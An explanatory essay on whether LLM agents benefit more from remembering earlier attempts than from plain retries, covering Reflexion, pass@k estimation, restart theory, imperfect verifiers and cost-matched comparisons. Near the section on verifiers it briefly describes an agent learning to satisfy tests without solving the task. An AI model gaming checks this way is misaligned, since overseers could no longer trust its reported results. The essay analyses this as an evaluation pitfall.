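# Do AI agents gain more from remembering earlier attempts than from simply trying again?

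## Attempts with memory and attempts without it

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. The model reads a description of the task and writes an action, such as a web search, a shell command or an edit to a file. Software executes the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. Such agents repair software, buy goods in online shops and answer research questions. They often fail, so developers let them try again, and many let them keep something from earlier tries, such as a page of notes, a written diagnosis of what went wrong or a better tool. An agent with such a memory often scores higher than the same agent with a single try. The gain could come from the memory, the extra tries or both, and a comparison against a single try doesn't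 separate their effects.

### What counts as an attempt

Researchers usually treat an agent as a model plus the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, call the surrounding part a scaffold, but it is also commonly called a harness. In their tests, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another, so "the same agent" has to mean the same model in the same harness.

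An attempt is one complete run at a task, from a fresh start to success, failure or a step limit. Some papers call it a trial, episode or rollout. Before the next attempt, the harness does a reset, which restores the starting conditions and clears the conversation. For example, a coding agent gets a clean copy of the code, and a shopping agent returns to the shop's front page. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, a set of rules for comparing retry methods, add that the agent cannot return to a promising halfway point. It must start from the beginning and reread anything the reset has changed.

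For most agents, the reset also erases anything learned during the attempt. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes this as the usual way to build and test agents: the agent takes a task, uses its tools, returns an answer and discards the rest. A memoryless retry is a new attempt with nothing derived from earlier attempts in the model's context.

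A retry without memory can differ from the attempt before it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws a token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical, but in practice it doesn't. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the load on a server varies, which changes how many requests it processes together and slightly shifts the numerical results. The environment also adds variation when a tool responds late or a command behaves differently the second time.

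Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two temperature settings, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project and automated unit tests check the repair. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and scores still varied at temperature 0. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Because every token becomes part of what the model reads afterwards, a trivial early difference can lead to a different plan of repair. Randomness even helped one model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness.

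### What an attempt can leave behind

Persistent state is anything from one attempt that a later attempt can use. Ding and colleagues define the term more broadly to include permissions, passwords and open commitments. The forms below are the ones that could plausibly raise an agent's success rate.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The next prompt contains every action and result of the failed attempt |
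| Note or fact | "This project runs its tests with a special command" |
| Reflection | "I searched the cupboards first; I should have started with the desk" |
| Skill or workflow | A script that logs in to a website, which the agent saved after it worked |
| Edited harness | The agent rewrites its own file-editing tool so that it rejects malformed edits |
| Best candidate so far | The fastest version of a program, from which the next attempt starts |
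| Changed weights | A short round of training on past attempts alters the model itself |

Most of the evidence concerns the first six forms and keeps the model's weights fixed. According to Ding and colleagues, agents with lasting memory also adapt this way in practice, mostly through stored reflections, past experiences and skill libraries, and seldom through further training. Fixed weights also make memory easier to test, because an experimenter can delete a note and run the agent again to see whether the note helped, whereas a single lesson is hard to remove from a set of weights.

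State can also survive where nobody meant to store it. Ding and colleagues point out that the effects of an agent's payments, messages and file deletions persist in the outside world and often can't literally be undone. If the agent finds half-finished files from its first attempt on the disk, its second attempt is not memoryless, even if the prompt contains nothing from the first.

### Reflexion and the extra attempt

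*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is a standard early statement of the idea that a written memory of failure makes an agent better. The agent makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it. The evaluator may be a set of unit tests, a simple rule or another call to a language model. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record of what it did and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores the reflection, resets the environment and gives the reflection to the model for the next attempt. This repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, and the model's weights never change.

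One example comes from ALFWorld, a collection of text games set in a household. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

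The reflection may well explain the improvement here, but the agent also got a second attempt. A single example cannot rule out that an agent retrying without memory would have noticed the lamp beside the mug and not walked away.

The paper's best-known result has the same problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), GPT-4 solved 91% with Reflexion and 80% without it. The 80% comes from one program per problem. With Reflexion, the model wrote a program, ran it against up to six unit tests it had written itself and, if any failed, wrote a reflection and then another program. Reflexion therefore gave GPT-4 self-written tests and extra attempts as well as reflections. An agent that wrote several programs independently and submitted the first to pass its own tests would have had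 the tests and extra attempts without the reflections. Shinn and colleagues report no such result for GPT-4. The nearest entry in their comparison is CodeT, which scores candidate programs with self-written tests, but it uses the weaker GPT-3.5.

One experiment bears on this question. It used 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single program and 68% with the full method, which combines tests, repeated programs and written reflections. Without the reflections, the score stayed at 60%. This is some evidence that the reflections help, though the eight-point gap is only four problems. The version without reflections still had a form of memory, because the model was working from the results of its failed tests. The experiment therefore compares memory with and without a written diagnosis.

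The figure highlighted in the paper's abstract gives no evidence that memory beats plain retries, but the paper's other experiments were more careful. In the ALFWorld runs, the baseline agent also got resets and new attempts, but no reflections. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts, while the agent with reflections went on to complete 130 of 134 tasks over twelve attempts. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the baselines also retried the questions they had failed and got none of them right, though later work with another model did not reproduce this result. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections brought no significant gain, and the authors stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

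### Counting successes over several attempts

The verifier is whatever determines whether an attempt has succeeded. It can be a set of unit tests, a reward from the environment, or a model acting as judge. Three scoring methods depend on it, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of ten tasks, with no memory of earlier attempts. It solves three tasks every time and four tasks never. It solves each of the other three only once, one on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the third. Each round of attempts therefore solves four of the ten tasks, so pass@1, the average over rounds, is 40%. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, so pass@3 is 60%, though estimating pass@k needs some care when attempts are few. Best-of-N means making N independent attempts and keeping the one chosen by a selection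 rule. Best-of-3 gives 60% with a perfect verifier and 40% on average with a random pick. With a fallible judge that picks the successful attempt for two of the three tasks solved only once, it gives 50%.

If the agent has a memory and three attempts per task, and solves six of the ten tasks, it does no better than its pass@3 without memory. The memory seems to add 20 points only if the result is compared with pass@1, which doesn't account for the extra attempts.

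The gap between these measures can be as wide in real results as in the invented example. Without memory, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% in the more elaborate of the two harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. It solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts. On roughly 37% of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and these are the tasks where trying again helps. For Devstral-2, a stronger agent, five attempts in its better harness raised the score from 63.5% to 76.2%. If either agent had kept notes between its five attempts and reached the same pass@5, the notes would have shown no benefit.

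Chen and colleagues had seen the same effect on single programs. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one program each, and 70.2% when it could write a hundred per problem and the unit tests picked out a correct one. They regarded repeated sampling as a rough stand-in for the way a programmer tries one approach after another, but noted that pass@k assumes an oracle, a selector that already knows the tests. A further-trained version of the model solved 37.7% with one program and 77.5% with a hundred and the oracle. Most of that gain was lost without a good verifier. When the selector instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token according to the model, the figure was 44.5%.

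An agent with memory also depends on its verifier. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, while GPT-4 scored 80.1% by writing a single program for each problem. Shinn and colleagues attributed the lower score to the tests Reflexion wrote for itself. About 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, and Reflexion stopped and submitted a program once it passed.

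Even a "memoryless" retry loop uses feedback if it stops at the first success, because each attempt has to be checked before the next one starts. In the HotPotQA runs, the check compared the agent's answer with the correct one. In ALFWorld, a rule ended the baseline agent's attempt if it repeated actions or took more than 30 in all. "Memoryless" describes only what the agent reads, and the procedure around it may still use information about how each attempt went. Outside a benchmark, there may be no signal to stop either a retry loop or a reflection loop when it succeeds.

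### The same task again, or a new one

People who argue for agent memory often conflate the claim that it helps on later attempts at the same task with the claim that it helps on tasks the agent has not met before. In the reflection about the mug and the lamp, the lamp's location on desk 1 is useful only in that room. The advice to look for the lamp before the mug might carry over to other rooms, or it might be wrong in most of them.

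Bai and colleagues sort several methods by how long their memory lasts. Reflexion keeps its reflections for further attempts at one task. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a running sheet of lessons across separate questions, and ACE builds up a "playbook" over a stream of different tasks. To compare all three on repeated attempts, Bai and colleagues had to limit the last two to failures on the current case and wipe their memory between cases. They mark these altered versions with an asterisk, and the results for them don't show how the originals perform on new tasks. Some set-ups fall between repeating a task and starting a new one. In their runs on MiniWoB, a collection of small exercises in using web pages, every attempt brings a fresh instance of the same type of exercise, so remembering the method can help even though the earlier answer may not.

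The most direct way to test whether memory helps an agent retry the same task is to compare it with an agent that retries without memory. Both attempt the task several times, to see whether the agent that reads about its failures gets further.

The claim that memory helps on new tasks needs a different baseline, because the agent has no earlier attempt at a new task to retry. Memory still takes compute, since the agent makes model calls to write the lessons and then reads a longer prompt on every later task. It should be compared with an agent that carries nothing between tasks and uses the same compute for extra attempts at each new one. If writing and reading a playbook for fifty tasks takes as much compute as fifty further attempts, the baseline agent should get two attempts per task. This comparison can favour memory when there is no verifier, because a second attempt helps only if something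 can pick the right one, whereas a good playbook can improve a single attempt that nobody can check.

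## What probability theory predicts for independent attempts

Suppose an agent without memory succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is pass@k for a single task. With p = 0.1, the agent has a 41% chance of solving the task within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten, although it is no better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

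The value of p can vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten independent attempts would have about an 84% chance of solving the second problem and a 5% chance of solving the third.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its tasks. Putting the average p into the formula gives too high a number, because extra attempts add little on easy tasks or very hard ones.

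For example, suppose an agent has p = 0.6 on half of the tasks and p = 0.05 on the other half, so the average is 0.325.

| Attempt | Tasks solved so far | Success rate of this attempt on tasks still unsolved | Tasks solved so far if p were 0.325 on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 21.3% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 13.3% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 8.8% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

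The success rate on unsolved tasks falls from 32.5% on the first attempt to 6.7% on the fifth, even though the agent has not changed. The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks, so 70% of the remaining tasks are hard. By the fifth attempt, nearly all of them are hard.

This matters when an experimenter gives an agent notes on its failures and counts how many of the failed tasks it then solves. If the agent solves 21% of them in this example, the notes have added nothing. They would look useful if that 21% were compared with the agent's first score on the same tasks, which was 0%, and harmful if it were compared with its first score on all tasks, which was 32.5%.

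*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages a 27% success rate per attempt. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the success rates measured for each problem give an expected 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Variation in task difficulty can even reverse which of two sets of results ranks higher as attempts increase. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 on three tasks with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has the higher pass@1, at 53% against 13%. After 20 attempts, the first set reaches 67% and the second 84%, because one task in the first set is still almost never solved. A method that raises pass@1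 can therefore lower pass@20 if it makes an agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve but eliminates its rare successes on the others.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

An experimenter doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. The simplest way is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

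pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If one attempt in ten succeeded, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the formula gives the true pass@k.

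Chen and colleagues showed that estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased result. It is too low on average, because an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. With p = 0.1 and five attempts per task, the true pass@5 is 41%, but this method gives 30% on average. In a comparison between memory and retries, this error would make the retries look worse than they are.

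Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes from an analysis of the estimator's sampling error that the number of attempts should be two to four times k. That may still be too few for tasks the agent rarely solves, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that reporting uncertainty is important when success probabilities are very small. For example, the HumanEval problem with p = 0.005 has a true pass@100 of 39%, but 37% of experiments with 200 attempts would produce no successes and estimate it as zero.

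### What happens over thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took repeated sampling much further than Chen and colleagues had, making up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and 250 per task on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. In the same harness, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

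The share of solved problems kept rising smoothly as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink by the same factor with each new attempt, so enough attempts should leave almost nothing to gain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way. Over a whole benchmark, however, the negative logarithm of pass@k often falls much more slowly, as a power law of roughly a·k^(−b). When pass@k is close to 100%, this quantity is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved.

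The spread of difficulty again explains this. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. As k grows, the remaining tasks have ever smaller values of p, and the number of attempts needed to solve them varies widely. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. If no task has a p close to zero, the benchmark's failure rate falls faster than a power law.

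An agent can therefore keep solving new tasks after hundreds of attempts without learning anything. For some tasks, p may be effectively zero. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

### The best score so far

Some tasks have a score, such as the speed of a program, instead of a pass-or-fail result. Researchers often plot the best score so far against the number of attempts, and this curve can only rise or stay level, whether or not the agent learns.

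If the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 about 2.5. If an agent's programs score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, its best score would be about 65 after ten attempts and 75 after a hundred. Its best score would rise quickly at first and more slowly later, a pattern people associate with learning. The chance that the nth attempt beats all earlier ones is 1/n, so a hundred attempts would produce about five record scores on average, counting the first.

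Measurement noise can produce the same curve without any real progress. If a hundred programs are equally fast but their timings vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the best timing will be about 5% better than the average. Timing that program again would show that it is no faster than the rest.

An experimenter can test whether an agent is learning by looking at the scores of new attempts instead of the running best. Without learning, the hundredth attempt scores as well on average as the first. This test works only if every attempt starts from scratch. An agent that starts from its best earlier program has persistent state, so its running best must be compared with the running best of the same number of independent attempts.

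### When to abandon an attempt

Computer scientists worked out long before language models that starting again can also save time. A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised procedure that always gives a correct answer but takes an unpredictable amount of time. Suppose a run has an even chance of taking 10 steps or 1,000, depending on an early choice. Running the algorithm to the end takes 505 steps on average, while restarting it whenever it has no answer after 10 steps takes two runs on average, or 20 steps.

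*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the general condition: restarting can save time if, at some point in a run, the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh run. In the example, a run without an answer after 10 steps has 990 left, while a fresh run takes 505 on average. The condition holds when a few runs take extremely long, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If every run takes exactly 100 steps, restarting only wastes the steps already taken.

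Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to stop every run at the same limit. If q(t) is the probability that a run finishes within t steps, the expected total time with a limit of t is t minus the sum of q over all shorter times, divided by q(t). The best limit minimizes this expected time. The 2007 paper applied the formula to training a small neural network and found a best limit of 418 passes through the data, although many other limits also saved time.

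The three authors also found a policy for an unknown distribution, with limits that follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. According to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible with full knowledge of the distribution. This factor can still make the policy slower than never restarting, for instance when all runs take equally long. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) also notes that not all randomised algorithms benefit from restarts.

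An agent's step limit works like the time limit in this theory. A fresh start without memory can do better than a longer attempt because it discards an early mistake and everything the agent wrote while building on it. A retrying agent's success rate also depends on how well the experimenter has chosen the limit. If the limit is too high, hopeless attempts use up the budget, and memory looks better than it should. The theory carries over only partly, because a Las Vegas algorithm detects when it has found a correct answer and an agent often doesn't.

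### What memory could add

So far p has stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Notes on a failed attempt can change p, most simply by ruling out what has already failed.

Suppose a task has ten possible strategies, one of which works. An agent without memory that picks one at random each time has a 41% chance of solving the task within five attempts, while an agent that never repeats a failed strategy has a 50% chance. But if writing and reading notes on failed strategies adds 40% to the cost of each attempt, five attempts with memory cost as much as seven without, which have a 52% chance of success.

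The advantage of elimination grows as the agent runs out of strategies. Six attempts with memory give a 60% chance of success, while eight retries, which cost the same, give 57%. Ten attempts with memory are certain to succeed, compared with a 77% chance for fourteen retries. Notes would hardly be worth their cost if there were a hundred strategies instead of ten, because five attempts would give a 5.0% chance with perfect elimination and 4.9% without it.

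Elimination also assumes that a failure proves the strategy wrong. Suppose the correct strategy works only half the time because the agent sometimes carries it out incorrectly. An agent that rules out every failed strategy then has a 50% chance of ruling out the correct one, so its overall chance of success can never exceed 50%. An agent that picks at random each time has a more than 50% chance of having succeeded by its fourteenth attempt.

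A useful note can do much more than rule out one option. If the agent learns something from its first failure that raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, it has a 63% chance of solving the task within five attempts. Seven retries without memory give only a 52% chance, so this memory is worth the extra resources it uses.

A wrong diagnosis has the opposite effect. If it sends the agent back to the same dead end and lowers p to 0.02, the probability of success within five attempts falls to 17%. Now suppose that half of the diagnoses are good and half are bad, and that the agent keeps its first one. The average p on the second attempt is 0.11, slightly better than without memory. Yet the probability of success within ten attempts is only 56%, compared with 65% for independent retries, because a bad diagnosis lowers the chance of success on every later attempt.

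Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of this in practice when they compared independent solutions to competition mathematics and programming problems with solutions written after the model had read its earlier ones. For the same number of solutions, the independent ones did better overall. Models that had read their earlier work reasoned for less time and produced more similar answers. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, although it had received the error messages from the failed test. The longer prompt probably doesn't explain the difference, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading earlier answers makes models explore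 less. Their evidence for this is mainly the similarity of the answers, which could have another cause.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The calculations for pass@k assume a perfect verifier. Suppose p = 0.1 and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Each attempt has a 0.1 probability of producing an accepted correct answer and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 probability of producing an accepted wrong one. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability 0.1/0.145, or about 69%, no matter how many retries the agent is allowed.

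Iyengar gives the general formula for the probability that an agent submits a correct answer within N attempts. It is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that an attempt is accepted, whether correct or not.

| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect verifier | Correct, verifier with 5% error | Wrong answer submitted, verifier with 5% error |
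|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 31% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on real programs. They let models retry until a program passed the original HumanEval tests, then checked that program with the much larger HumanEval+ test set. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the first tests were correct less often than a single, unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not have caught up with any number of retries.

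Stroebl and colleagues also report that the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if computing costs nothing. This result needs stronger assumptions than the ceiling does, namely that a wrong answer is worse than no answer and that tasks differ in difficulty. The value of Iyengar's formula never falls as N grows, so on a benchmark that gives zero for both wrong and missing answers, further retries can't lower the expected score. If all tasks were equally hard, accepted answers would be equally reliable at every attempt, so the agent should either continue until one was accepted or not start.

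When tasks differ in difficulty, programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87 on 58% of the tasks and 0.13 on the rest, and the tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that passes and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and these chances are 15% and 21%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. The best number of attempts varies between language models. In their measurements, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with further attempts for some models and slowly for others, such as the Code Llama family, for which many more attempts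 were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

A verifier can catch a larger share of a weak model's wrong programs and still leave more wrong ones among those it accepts, because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues found more wrong programs among the accepted programs of weaker models. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, these acceptance rates would make about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs wrong, and 12% of the weak model's.

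Verifiers also reject correct answers, which is harmful when the agent has only one attempt. In Iyengar's data from SWE-Bench-Verified, filtering single attempts through a language-model judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. Adding judges doesn't always help, since a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

When the verifier is imperfect, memory can raise the ceiling on success, which retries alone cannot do. If notes raise p from 0.1 to 0.2 and the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, the ceiling rises from 69% to 83%. But an agent that has read the results of earlier tests may learn to satisfy the tests without solving the task. If the verifier then accepted 15% of its wrong answers, the ceiling would drop to about 63%, lower than without memory, even though p had doubled.

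## How to make the comparison fair

In an earlier example, taking notes made each attempt use 40% more resources, so the fair comparison was between five attempts with memory and seven without it. In a real experiment, researchers have to measure that increase, and the result depends on whether they count attempts, tokens, money or time. Each of these measures is reasonable, depending on the question the researchers want to answer.

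### What to match

| Both agents get the same | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Does memory make the next attempt more likely to succeed, whatever it costs? |
| Steps per attempt | Does the agent use its steps better, or does it only take more of them? |
| Generated tokens | Should the model write a reflection or another attempt? |
| Generated and input tokens | Is the memory still worthwhile once reading it counts as a cost? |
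| Money | Which method should a user with a fixed budget buy? |
| Time | Which method gives the better result by a deadline? |
| Feedback | Does the gain come from remembering, or from information the other agent never saw? |
| Rule for choosing the final answer | Does the gain come from better attempts, or from better selection among them? |

Giving both agents the same number of attempts makes sense when attempts are limited, for example when a website locks an account after six failures. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, both agents share the same first attempt, may make up to six in all, and have the same step limit and feedback. But they can use different numbers of model calls and tokens. After each failure, the agent with memory gets at least one extra model call to analyze what went wrong, which the retrying agent doesn't get.

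This extra thinking can use as many tokens as several attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) includes a test of small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, using a version of Reflexion that always writes three reflections and four answers. Each run generated as many tokens as 4.0 to 6.6 independent answers, depending on the model and the problems. Matching the number of answers instead of the number of tokens would have given the baseline only four answers.

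Comparing the two methods over the same number of attempts can also hide a saving, because memory can make each attempt shorter. *VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 programming tasks for which earlier work on the same project holds a useful lesson. With the lesson in its prompt, the model GLM-5 took 66 steps per attempt instead of 77 and read about a fifth fewer tokens. But these figures leave out the computation needed to produce the lesson.

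An agent with memory and one that simply retries should get the same feedback, because a memory can pass on information that a retrying agent never receives. If a note quotes the hidden test that failed, the next attempt has a clue to the answer. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, guard against this in their tests of Recuris, a harness that edits an agent's memory after failures. When Recuris works on a single task, the model that writes the memory sees the instructions, the record of the failed attempt and the fact that it failed, but never the tests. Bai and colleagues left out two well-known methods because those methods observe the results of extra actions outside the counted attempts.

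The rule for choosing the final answer can matter more than the memory. Mirzaei sampled eight solutions from Qwen2.5-3B for each of 150 competition problems and chose between them in two ways. The most common answer was correct for 69.3% of the problems, but the solution the model picked was correct for 52.0%. If an agent with memory used one rule and an agent without memory used the other, the difference in their scores could look like an effect of memory.

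Both sides also need the same number of candidates to choose from. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) describes a method that writes four candidate memories for each task. Without memory, the model Devstral-Small solved an average of 39.25% of the tasks over four runs, and 43.00% counting only the best of the four. The paper therefore compares the best of four memories with the best of four independent runs.

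### Tokens, prices and time

Mirzaei counts generated tokens because, unlike the cost of input, their number doesn't depend on how a provider stores and processes prompts. Mirzaei acknowledges that this favours the methods under test. In self-selection, the model has to read all eight solutions to pick the best, so it reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for a simple vote. When the two methods were matched on generated tokens, self-selection trailed voting by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B on the competition problems. Including input tokens in the match widened the gap to 16.8 points.

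Input makes up a much larger share of the tokens agents use, because they reread their growing record at every step. In *VibeMemBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 1.67 million tokens per attempt, 87 times the 19,100 it wrote.

Remembering and retrying can be compared by how much money each costs. *Learning Query-Aware Budget-Tier Routing for Runtime Agent Memory* (2026) adds up the tokens of all model calls and applies separate prices to input and output. Many providers also charge less for cached input, which is text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed. This discount can considerably change the cost of memory relative to retrying.

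Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and its record grows steadily to 40,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. Over the attempt, the model reads about a million tokens and generates 20,000. After the attempt fails, a model reads the record once more and writes a 1,000-token note, which then appears in all 50 prompts of the next attempt. Assume a cached input token costs a tenth as much as a new one, and a generated token costs five times as much as a new input token.

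| How the experimenter counts | Cost of the note, as a share of an attempt |
|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 5% |
| All tokens | 9% |
| Money, if the agent's own model writes the note from the cached record | 6% |
| Money, if a second model with the same prices writes it and has no cached record | 22% |

Over ten attempts, nine such notes would use the equivalent of half an attempt by the first count and almost two attempts by the last, even if the agent kept only the latest note. A study that compares methods at equal spending should therefore also publish its token counts, so that readers can recalculate the result when prices change.

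Retrying can be faster than learning from earlier attempts even when it doesn't use fewer tokens. Independent attempts can run at the same time, while an agent that learns from a failed attempt has to wait for that attempt to finish. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), four attempts by a 7-billion-parameter coding model took only 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times as long.

### Spreading the cost of a reusable memory

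A memory for new tasks usually has a large initial cost and a small cost per use. *MemoryCPT* (2026) divides the cost of building the memory by the number of later questions and adds the cost of answering each one. Dividing the extra cost per task by the cost of an attempt gives the number of retries that the memory displaces:

extra retries per task = (build cost / number of later tasks + added cost per task) / cost of one attempt

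Suppose building a memory takes as much compute as 200 attempts, and each use adds as much as 0.1 attempt. Spread over 400 later tasks, the extra compute equals 200/400 + 0.1 = 0.6 retries per task. Over 100 tasks, it equals 2.1 retries per task.

Suppose the baseline agent gets those retries and has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If a perfect verifier lets it retry only the tasks it has failed, it will solve 48% of the tasks with an average of 1.6 attempts per task and 93% with an average of 3.1. A memory that raised single-attempt success from 30% to 60% would therefore be better than retrying over 400 tasks but worse over 100. The baseline would solve fewer tasks if they varied in difficulty or if it had no verifier.

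*Memorix* (2026) reports actual costs for 99 tasks that share one memory. Running the tasks without memory cost $8.80 in total. The Memorix system cost $1.66 to build, and running the tasks with it cost $8.18, slightly less than without memory. Including the build, Memorix cost about 12% more and used about 21% more tokens. The difference in money would have paid for only 0.12 retries per task. A competing system, MemOS, cost about $973 to build, which brings its total to $9.94 per task over the same 99 tasks. That would have paid for about 110 extra attempts at each task without memory.

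The number of later tasks that will use a memory is easy to overstate. *MemoryCPT* spreads the build cost over all 314 questions in a test set, but a user with 30 questions would pay about ten times as much per question for the same memory. The build cost also has to include failed attempts. Yu and colleagues ran Recuris thirteen times on one benchmark, looking for lessons that would carry over between tasks, and no run produced an update that passed the system's own checks.

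*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning architecture, also counts retrieval, verifier calls and recovery from failures as costs, which studies can easily miss. *MemDelta* (2026) found that the memory system Mem0 cost 50 times as much as a plain search through the stored text but only tied with it on the questions where it could compare the two.

### The runs a fair test needs

A fair test needs five sets of runs on the same tasks: a single attempt, memoryless retries, attempts with memory, attempts with irrelevant text in place of the memory, and a repeat of the runs without memory. The first three separate the effect of memory from that of extra attempts. The irrelevant text serves as a placebo, since any addition to a prompt can change what a model does. The repeat measures how much the score varies by chance.

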